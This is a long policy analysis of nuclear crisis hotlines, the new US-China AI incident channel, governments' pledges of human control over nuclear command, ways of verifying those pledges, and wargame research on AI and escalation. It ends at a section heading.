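The hotline has always carried text rather than voice. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes typed messages sent by transatlantic cable and by radio. Fax machines replaced the teletypes in the 1980s, and since 2008 the two sides have exchanged e-mail over a secure link. Text is slower than speech, but it gives translators time and leaves less room to misjudge someone's tone.

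In 1971 the two governments agreed for the first time on when to use the line. Each would immediately report any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained nuclear incident that could increase the risk of war. In September 1976 they updated the arrangement with a protocol on NUCFLASH messages, the most urgent category of report about such incidents, which took effect in March 1977. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

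Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also run nuclear risk reduction centers, which exchange routine notices around the clock. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and specifies the launch and impact areas. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian crew who took the rocket for a possible missile.

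China and the United States have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Callers must give 48 hours' notice to use the military line (Logogram, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*), which is almost 100 times the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

India and Pakistan connected their directors general of military operations by hotline after their 1971 war, and the two offices normally speak every week. The countries have also agreed to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead and to report nuclear weapons accidents immediately.

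### Calls answered, refused and never made

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the first serious exchange on the Washington-Moscow hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. The two sides sent about 20 messages in six days. In one, President Johnson explained that American aircraft were on their way to help the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

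The US-China lines have a poorer record. Logogram reports that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the military line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023.

A hotline described as "dormant" may have had calls that went unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the balloon, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An analyst who recorded the episode as a quiet period would miss this failure. She says this is because no Chinese official wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response,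 which may take days. If she is right, better equipment would not help much.

India did not use a hotline to alert Pakistan in March 2022, when it accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistani territory. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days after the launch, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests did not apply, because it covers only ballistic missiles and this was not a test. India first blamed a technical malfunction, but five months later it dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

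Two governments can still be communicating when one of their lines is silent. On November 20, 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. The next day, Russia warned the United States through the risk reduction center about 30 minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

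On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, artillery and drones.

The military hotline between India and Pakistan failed at the start of the fighting but worked at the end. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said on May 11 that he had tried to reach his counterpart on May 7 to explain the strikes. He said Pakistan had turned him away and warned of a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman also said India had made contact and Pakistan had refused to talk until it had retaliated, but he described the Indian message as a request for a ceasefire. On May 10, Ghai's counterpart called him, and they agreed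 to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

India and Pakistan still disagree about why the fighting stopped. President Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly. American officials did phone both sides, and Pakistan's foreign minister said that the two national security advisers had also been in contact. An analyst with a complete log of the military hotline could date the calls but could not tell from it which conversation persuaded anyone.

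Fabricated media spread throughout the fighting between India and Pakistan. In an altered video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. Clips from a video game circulated as combat footage. Indian television channels also falsely reported an attack on Karachi's port, though such a report does not require AI. India's chief of defense staff, General Anil Chauhan, later said the armed forces had spent about 15 percent of their time countering false narratives.

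The part autonomous weapons played is much less clear. Both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones, including Israeli-made Harops. A Harop circles over an area and then dives into its target. It can home in on a radar's signals by itself or follow an operator's directions. Neither government has published records showing which drones chose their own targets, so a count of drones does not measure how much autonomy was involved.

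Several claims directly concerned nuclear weapons. On May 10 Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear arsenal. The defense minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. Rumors also circulated that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, though that does not establish where every missile landed.

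People also disagree about how close the crisis came to nuclear use. Trump has claimed that he prevented a nuclear war, while Chauhan thought the fighting was far below the nuclear threshold. Both had reasons to describe it as they did. Korda, whose estimates of nuclear forces appear in SIPRI's yearbook, said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites and disinformation from third parties had together risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis.

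The crisis is good evidence that fabricated media now appear within hours of the first strikes between nuclear-armed states. But nobody has shown publicly that a commander or leader acted on a fake, so the crisis is weak evidence that AI raised the risk of nuclear war.

### Fake messages before and after AI

An older and much simpler fake had a clearer military effect. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Indian minister denied making the call, although Pakistani officials at first maintained that it had come from his ministry. In 2016, after a fake news story attributed a threat of nuclear attack to Israel, Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

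AI voice cloning makes a call like the one in 2008 easier to fake, especially on an ordinary telephone. An encrypted line with known operators at both ends is harder to imitate. But fakes elsewhere can still persuade a leader who uses such a line that the other side has already attacked, or make a genuine reassurance look like a trick.

Chinese and American experts have proposed some defenses. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases, from the initial malfunction or decision to the victim's response. In a reply in the same publication, Colin Kahl suggests that the two governments promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants crisis channels to include technical checks that help distinguish a system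 failure from a hostile act.

Verifying who sent a message is easier than verifying that its contents are true. A code can prove that a message came from Beijing, but not that Beijing is telling the truth about what its software did.

### Why more calls can be good or bad news

Hotline calls can increase because there are more crises or because governments handle them better, and they can decrease because relations are calm or because governments refuse to talk. Some messages are also unrelated to crises. Operators test the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour, and the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Those notices stopped because of a political dispute, so the total number of messages would have fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to AI.

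Five measures would say more than the total:

- calls per crisis, leaving out tests and routine contacts
- the time it takes to reach someone with authority to discuss the problem
- the share of attempts that go unanswered or refused
- the number of required notifications that a government fails to send, or that do not reach the right people
- the number of genuine messages that the recipient doubts, and of fakes that the recipient believes

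The table below uses invented numbers for two rival states. It compares the five years before they adopted military AI with two possible versions of the five years after.

| | Before | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Attempted calls | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per crisis | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Unanswered | 5 (25%) | 20 (50%) | 4 (10%) |
| Typical time to reach someone with authority | 2 hours | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
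| Notifications missed, out of 100 due | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Genuine messages doubted | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Attempted calls double in both versions. Version A would count against stability because there are twice as many crises and officials handle each one worse, with completed calls per crisis falling from 3.75 to 2.5. In version B, there are no more crises than before and completed calls per crisis rise to 9. That would count in favor of stability, unless the later crises needed more discussion because they were longer or more severe.

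The small sample limits what an analyst could conclude. One government that refuses to talk throughout a single crisis may account for all five unanswered calls in the first column, so the effective sample size is closer to the four crises than to the twenty calls. Redialing can also inflate the count. If an officer tries the same number five times in an hour, the log should record one attempt to communicate.

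None of the five measures shows whether AI is the cause. To judge that, we would need each entry to record what the call was about. AI would be a likely cause if the four additional crises in version A all began with autonomous systems doing something nobody had ordered, but not if they began with border clashes between soldiers.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but referred to AI incidents instead, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Ruhl (2024) had argued for such a channel two years earlier in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents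 Hotline*.

The channel still seemed unfinished two months later. In a speech reported on November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Brookings' announcement of a November 23 discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes the two countries as still moving forward with the channel. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or that anyone has used it.

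They also have not published rules for what to report. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that the 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline worked because both superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident. The criticism is fair, but the hotline also operated for eight years before the two sides agreed on when to use it.

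Specialists have suggested different thresholds for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes reporting cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American research organization, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents to it.

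The most detailed proposals for a military hotline come from a track-two dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk without committing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds since October 2019 (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In September 2026, two participants, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang proposed limits on AI around nuclear command and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

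He worries that automated cyber systems could escalate a dispute faster than people can intervene. One country's defensive software might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might treat that response as an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first country could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. But a real attacker could send the same message to gain time, so the recipient would want evidence, such as an immediate halt to the activity.

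Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when The Straits Times reported on them, and supporters of dialogue disagree about how ambitious it should be. Sun would rather deepen the existing US-Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear weapons than rush into substantive military talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot reasonably be expected to produce a crisis-management mechanism with defined red lines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modeled on the two countries' existing talks about military safety at sea. They argue that such contacts last when they are regular, narrow in subject and practically useful to both sides.

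War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. Its creation alone is therefore little evidence of lower risk. Regular tests would be somewhat better evidence, and a prompt answer during a real incident would be much better, particularly if relations were bad. The 48-hour rule and past unanswered calls are good reasons to wait for such an answer before giving the channel much credit for reducing risk.

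### What outsiders learn, and when

During a crisis, outsiders hear mainly about the calls that governments want to publicize. India and the United States announced the ceasefire of May 10, 2025, within hours. Ghai revealed his failed attempt to call on May 7 four days later, once the fighting had stopped. Callers have a motive to publicize refusals, because these make the other side look reckless, but the side that refused has little reason to disclose it.

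If an officer clears up a misunderstanding in ten minutes, neither side may ever mention it, so the public record probably overrepresents failures. The record also includes little of what the two sides said to each other. Historians may have to wait decades for that, and the 1976 protocol suggests that even the rules for urgent messages can stay secret for 36 years after they take effect.

Outside observers would probably learn of a conspicuous refusal to talk within a few days, the cause of an accident within months, and the content of most messages only after decades. Fabricated videos circulate publicly, and fact-checkers often expose them within days, but evidence of whether a leader believed one may emerge only from memoirs or archives. Governments could shorten some of these delays without revealing any conversation by publishing yearly totals of attempted calls, refusals and missed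 notifications.

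## Agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, and whether they can be verified

No public agreement on AI in nuclear forces goes as far as the 1971 US-Soviet promise to report unexplained nuclear incidents. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but none has publicly committed to report how it uses AI in its nuclear forces or to let anyone check.

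### Five levels of commitment

A commitment is better evidence if it limits what a government may do and reveals facts that the government might prefer to hide. By that standard, a government's statement of its own policy is the weakest evidence, and an obligation with inspections is the strongest.

| Commitment | How far it constrains | What others learn | Examples on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
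| Unilateral statement | The government chooses the words and can change them | Its preferred wording | Statements by the US, Russia, China, the UK, India and Pakistan |
| Joint statement | Withdrawal would annoy the partner | Where the governments agree | US–UK–French working paper, 2022; Biden–Xi statement, 2024 |
| Political declaration | Not legally binding, but many states endorse the same text | Who endorses it and who stays out | Political Declaration, 2023; Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
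| Notification duty | The state must report specified events | Dated facts, as reported by the state itself | None; the new US-China channel has no published reporting rules |
| Inspected obligation | Legally binding | Facts that the other side can check | None |

National laws and United Nations resolutions are hard to place on this scale. A national law binds only one state, but officials who ignore it may have to answer to that state's legislators or courts. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding, though the recorded votes show which governments object.

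### What the governments have promised

The most far-reaching wording is in a working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most countries have given up nuclear weapons under that treaty, which recognizes five nuclear powers. The three governments promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower promise.

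A warning center could install software that discards satellite readings it classes as harmless before any officer sees them. Leaders would still decide whether to launch, so the software would be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement. It might break the 2022 promise, because filtering the readings helps inform the decision, but a government could argue that the filtering was not "critical". Most uses of AI that worry researchers also come before the launch decision.

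The other pledges also differ in what they cover:

- The US Congress wrote a version into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It says AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. This is a statement of policy about carrying out orders, and it does not mention the warnings and advice that reach the president.
- In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. Its 2022 predecessor had referred to "all actions critical to" them. The new wording could mean a person at every step or only a person somewhere in the process.
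- Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest leaders.
- China's white paper of November 2025 called for people to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to be under human control.
- Britain pledged in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever use it makes of AI.
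- India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan has said that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear powers to endorse it.

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so its silence may have nothing to do with AI.

Su and colleagues found that states had yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. They also note that NC3 refers mainly to command-and-control software in China, whereas the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment on NC3 but apply it to different systems. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle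 of human oversight into practice.

### Political declarations and UN votes

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Its voluntary guidelines cover, for example, testing and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The February 2023 draft repeated the 2022 working paper's promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version in November omitted it. More than 50 states have since endorsed the declaration, but because of that omission, the number of endorsements does not measure support for human control of nuclear weapons.

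The Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, repeated the nuclear promise. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed the document. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) observes that, despite rapid technical progress, efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still center on keeping a human in the loop.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) until states eliminate nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says the resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming this principle and stresses the need for confidence-building measures.

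The Assembly also passes a broader resolution on military AI. The 2025 figures are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the 2024 figures are from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

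| Subject and vote | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, UK, US |

Britain, France and the United States voted against a resolution whose demand for human control resembles their own 2022 promise. RSIS says that all the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution covers the whole of NC3 and the elimination of nuclear weapons. The three Western governments may have objected to either part, or to other countries supervising their nuclear forces, so their votes do not show that they now want machines to control nuclear weapons.

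The United States supported the broader resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), its delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over AI. Six months later, the same administration renewed the American promise on nuclear weapons. The change of vote is therefore good evidence that the American attitude to international regulation has changed, but not that its attitude to nuclear automation has.

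Russia prefers to set its own rules. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear definition in international law. That criticism is partly fair, since states use the terms so differently, but an agreement without any such term would leave each state to decide what counts as control. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution leaves out military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

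### The meetings of 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, as a later UN resolution noted (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The conference therefore produced no agreed commitment on AI, although governments' reports to it contained the new American and Russian wording. The lack of consensus is weak evidence about AI, because the two previous conferences also failed, in 2015 over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russian objections to text about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

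*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members met in Geneva in June for three days of informal talks on military AI, the first such gathering under UN auspices. The talks were meant for exchanging views, not negotiating. AI in nuclear command was on the First Committee's agenda again that autumn. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that an Indian member of parliament told the committee in October that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. India had said the same in February.

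In July, about 200 people, including Nobel laureates, AI specialists, senior Catholic clergy and former national leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration at the end of a conference in Italy, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026). They asked for a treaty to ban the "irresponsible" integration of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems and to guarantee meaningful human control, according to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Roma firma la pace del futuro* (2026). The signatories cannot commit any government, and the treaty would have to define "irresponsible", a difficulty governments have so far avoided.

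### Why human control is hard to verify

A state can change its software without any change that a satellite could photograph. A 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia had this problem. That January, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither government could verify that the other had complied, because the targets were data in computers and crews could restore them within minutes. The agreement may have improved relations, but it gave neither side lasting information about the other's missiles.

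Inspection would also expose secrets. Inspectors who examined warning software closely enough to understand it might learn which signals it misses. Their government could then plan an attack the software would not detect, or fake signals that would set off an alarm. States that doubt their second-strike capability have the most to fear from inspection, even though they are the ones other states have the most reason to inspect.

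The third difficulty is that a person may approve whatever a machine proposes. Suppose software sends an officer 200 assessments a year, of which four are wrong. An officer who catches every error approves 196 of them, or 98 percent, while one who never checks approves all 200. If an inspector watches 20 assessments chosen at random, the careless officer will approve all 20, and the careful one will do the same about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). In those cases the inspector would confirm that a human was in the loop but not learn whether the human was exercising any control.

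### What different checks could prove

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a cost-benefit study, proposes managing the risks partly through limits that states impose on themselves. It also suggests that AI could help strengthen human oversight. The study acknowledges that international restrictions would be hard to verify. Several partial checks are possible even if full verification is not.

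The easiest measure is for governments to describe their procedures to each other. A useful description would state what software may do and what a person must do at each step from sensor to launch order. It would show whether two governments mean the same thing by human control, and give officials, legislators and defectors something definite to compare with what they have seen. Current promises are so vague that hardly any action would break them. Even a detailed description could not prove that anyone follows the procedure.

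Foreign officers could also observe exercises. The Vienna Document, agreed by European states and their partners, already provides for observers at large conventional exercises. Observers of a nuclear command exercise could confirm that people took part and measure how long they spent on each decision. They would learn more if the host let them plant errors in the software's output. An officer who approves everything would miss all of five planted errors, while an officer who catches each error with a probability of 90 percent would have a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five. The main weakness is that the host chooses the crew and the crew knows that foreigners are watching, so a good result would show that the officers can supervise the software but not that they routinely do.

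Technical attestation could detect changes to software. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. A tamper-resistant chip could compute the hash of the software on a warning computer and sign it, and inspectors could compare it with the hash from their last visit without reading the software. A match would be strong evidence that this computer was still running the same program. It would not show what the program does, or whether the host actually relies on a different computer for warning. Both sides would also have to trust the chip, since the host would worry that it contained a means of spying and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it.

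Routine security updates would also complicate verification, because each one changes the software's hash. The two governments could agree to announce updates in advance. Those announcements might be the most useful part of the arrangement, because they would give analysts the dates they need to compare false alarms before and after a change.

A limit on links between sensors and launch systems is probably the most promising check, because it concerns physical equipment. The rule might ban any cable or radio link that carries data directly from a warning computer to a launch computer, so that an officer has to read the warning on one machine and enter an order on another. Inspectors could trace the cables in a particular room, but they could not rule out a hidden link elsewhere. The rule would guard against fully automatic launch but would do little about automation bias, because the officer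 could still copy whatever the first machine recommends.

As a related measure, Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Because software is hard to inspect, a firebreak would be easier to verify if it were a mechanical switch or a missing cable.

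| Check | Could show | Could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Description of procedures | What a government says each person and program does | Whether practice matches the description |
| Observing exercises, with planted errors | Whether a chosen crew can catch mistakes | How other crews behave in a real crisis |
| Technical attestation | Whether one computer's software has changed | What the software does, or what undeclared computers do |
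| Limits on sensor-to-launch links | That a direct link is absent at an inspected site | That no link exists elsewhere, or that officers think for themselves |

### What New START revealed

Inspectors had an easier task under New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons from 2011. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, which partly explains why independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher.

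Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Each missile had an identification number, and the two sides notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile after they arrived and count its warheads. The host covered the warheads first, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

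This system worked because a state would have had to cheat on many missiles to gain a real advantage, and cheating on that scale is easier to find. If a state secretly put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, inspectors who examined ten missiles at random in a year would have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But automatic launch might require only one forbidden link. If one of 400 computers in a command system could send a launch order by itself, inspectors who examined ten at random would have a 2.5 percent chance of examining that one, and they might not recognize it. Covers would not help, because inspectors would need to know what the software does.

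Most of the information that New START provided had stopped coming before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped providing the treaty's data and notices, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended the legal limits, the right to ask for inspectors to return, and a mutual promise not to interfere with the satellites and other means each side used to monitor the other.

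The expiry of New START made AI's effects on nuclear postures harder to detect, although it took away no direct evidence about AI, since the treaty did not cover software or the people who make launch decisions. To find out whether fear of AI tracking is changing Russia's deployments, analysts must first know what those deployments are. With the treaty's data, Kristensen and Korda could have told more easily how much of the 2025 rise in their Russian estimate was a real change.

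The two countries also lost experience that would be hard to replace. New START relied on inspection methods that Washington and Moscow had developed since the 1980s. Any agreement on AI would need people on both sides who know how to inspect a secret site without learning more than they should, and that knowledge fades as inspectors retire.

### What a signature shows

States sometimes make agreements because danger has grown. The hotline of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, and it was a sign of falling risk only if it reduced the danger by more than the crisis had revealed. Similarly, a burst of pledges about AI could mean that governments have become more careful or that they have seen something alarming.

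States also sign pledges because they give up nothing by signing. Suppose that 95 percent of governments that intend to keep people in control would sign a simple pledge, as would 90 percent of those that intend to automate. An analyst who initially considers the two intentions equally likely should raise her estimate that a signatory will keep people in control from 50 percent to only 51 percent. A refusal would be more informative, because only 5 percent of the first group would refuse, compared with 10 percent of the second. She should then raise her estimate that the government intends to automate from 50 percent to 67 percent.

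An offer to admit inspectors would be stronger evidence. If 40 percent of careful governments would make it and only 5 percent of the others would, the same analyst should become 89 percent confident that people will stay in control. All these percentages are invented. The calculation assumes that governments accept or refuse because of their intentions about AI, but the votes of 2025 show that they often have other reasons.

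A state may keep an unverified pledge if doing so is in its interest. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so governments have a reason to keep people in control even if nobody is checking. Limits on missile numbers differ because each side might gain by cheating. But the incentive to keep people in control is weakest in the states that matter most here, those whose leaders fear that an attack could kill them before they can respond. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its program. It evidently thought the weapons were worth having, and a government might come to think the same of automatic retaliation.

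A few events would be more informative than another general pledge:

- A state that doubts its second-strike capability accepts a detailed definition of human control, or invites foreign observers to a command exercise. Either would count in favor of stability.
- A government keeps its pledge after a change of leadership. The American pledge has now survived the move from Biden to Trump, who opposed much of his predecessor's approach to regulating AI. This is modest evidence that the military and both parties support it.
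- A government drops its pledge or quietly narrows it, for example by no longer mentioning the information that reaches leaders. This would count against stability, especially if officials had recently praised automated warning.
- A state refuses a check that exposes few secrets, such as exchanging descriptions of procedures, after its rivals have accepted it.
- Documents or several independent witnesses show that software can issue a launch order with no person involved. This would be strong evidence of danger, although a state might defend such a system as a last resort that makes an early launch unnecessary.

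### How long each would take to appear

Governments publish pledges almost at once, since publicity is their main purpose. UN votes become public the same day, but the General Assembly normally considers a given disarmament resolution at most once a year. NPT review conferences usually take place every five years. A legislature can pass a law within a year, but if the law requires reports, the first would come some time later.

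Binding agreements with inspections take much longer. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, and it took effect ten months after they signed it, but they were counting familiar weapons using established methods. For an inspected agreement on nuclear software, negotiators would first have to agree on what it covered, so five to ten years seems an optimistic estimate even if the major powers wanted one. The lack of such an agreement in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that any country had automated part of its nuclear operations.

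Breaches would probably take the longest to discover. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments detailed evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, reportedly entered service in 1985, and Bruce Blair described it to Western readers in 1993. Both disclosures depended on people deciding to talk, and the second came after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A state that secretly removed people from its launch process today might hide the change for ten years or more.

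## Wargames and experiments with human participants

Foreign inspectors would struggle to learn whether officers in a warning center use their own judgment or just follow the software's recommendations. Researchers can study this by giving AI to some participants in a simulated crisis and comparing what they do with what the others do. AI's effect on behavior is easier to establish this way than from alert levels or hotline calls, but the participants know the crisis isn't real.

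### Four kinds of study

In a seminar game, a group of experts talks through one crisis. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from a research center at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes wargames as a way to find and test ideas for ending such a conflict on good terms. An article in War on the Rocks argues that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how and why players decide, so the discussion afterwards is essential. A seminar game can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not that AI caused the escalation, because nobody played the same crisis without AI.

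*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reported on a RAND game between forces that relied heavily on AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. Both are useful warnings, but one game isn't enough to estimate how often either would happen. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

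In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution held a game in Washington with political staffers and China specialists. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a journalist who took part, describes how the game illustrated that an AI-enabled defensive system might push a crisis over Taiwan out of control. The organizers scripted part of the story, so it is better evidence of what specialists fear than of what AI would do. The journalist also agreed not to quote the other players, so readers learn little about their reasoning.

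In a repeated game, many teams face the same crisis and the researchers vary one feature at random. If there are enough teams and those with the feature behave differently, the feature is the likely cause. A survey experiment applies the same method to hundreds or thousands of people, who each read a short scenario and answer questions. It measures average effects more precisely, but respondents answer within minutes and have no colleagues to overrule them.

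Military exercises use real crews, equipment and procedures, but commanders hold them to train people and test plans, and rarely repeat one without the new software for comparison. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions the Global Information Dominance Exercise, an American series that tests how military commands would work together with AI support.

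Exercises can also create danger. In 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) attributes part of that scare to VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators had fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed.

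### Confidence and fear in the cyber games

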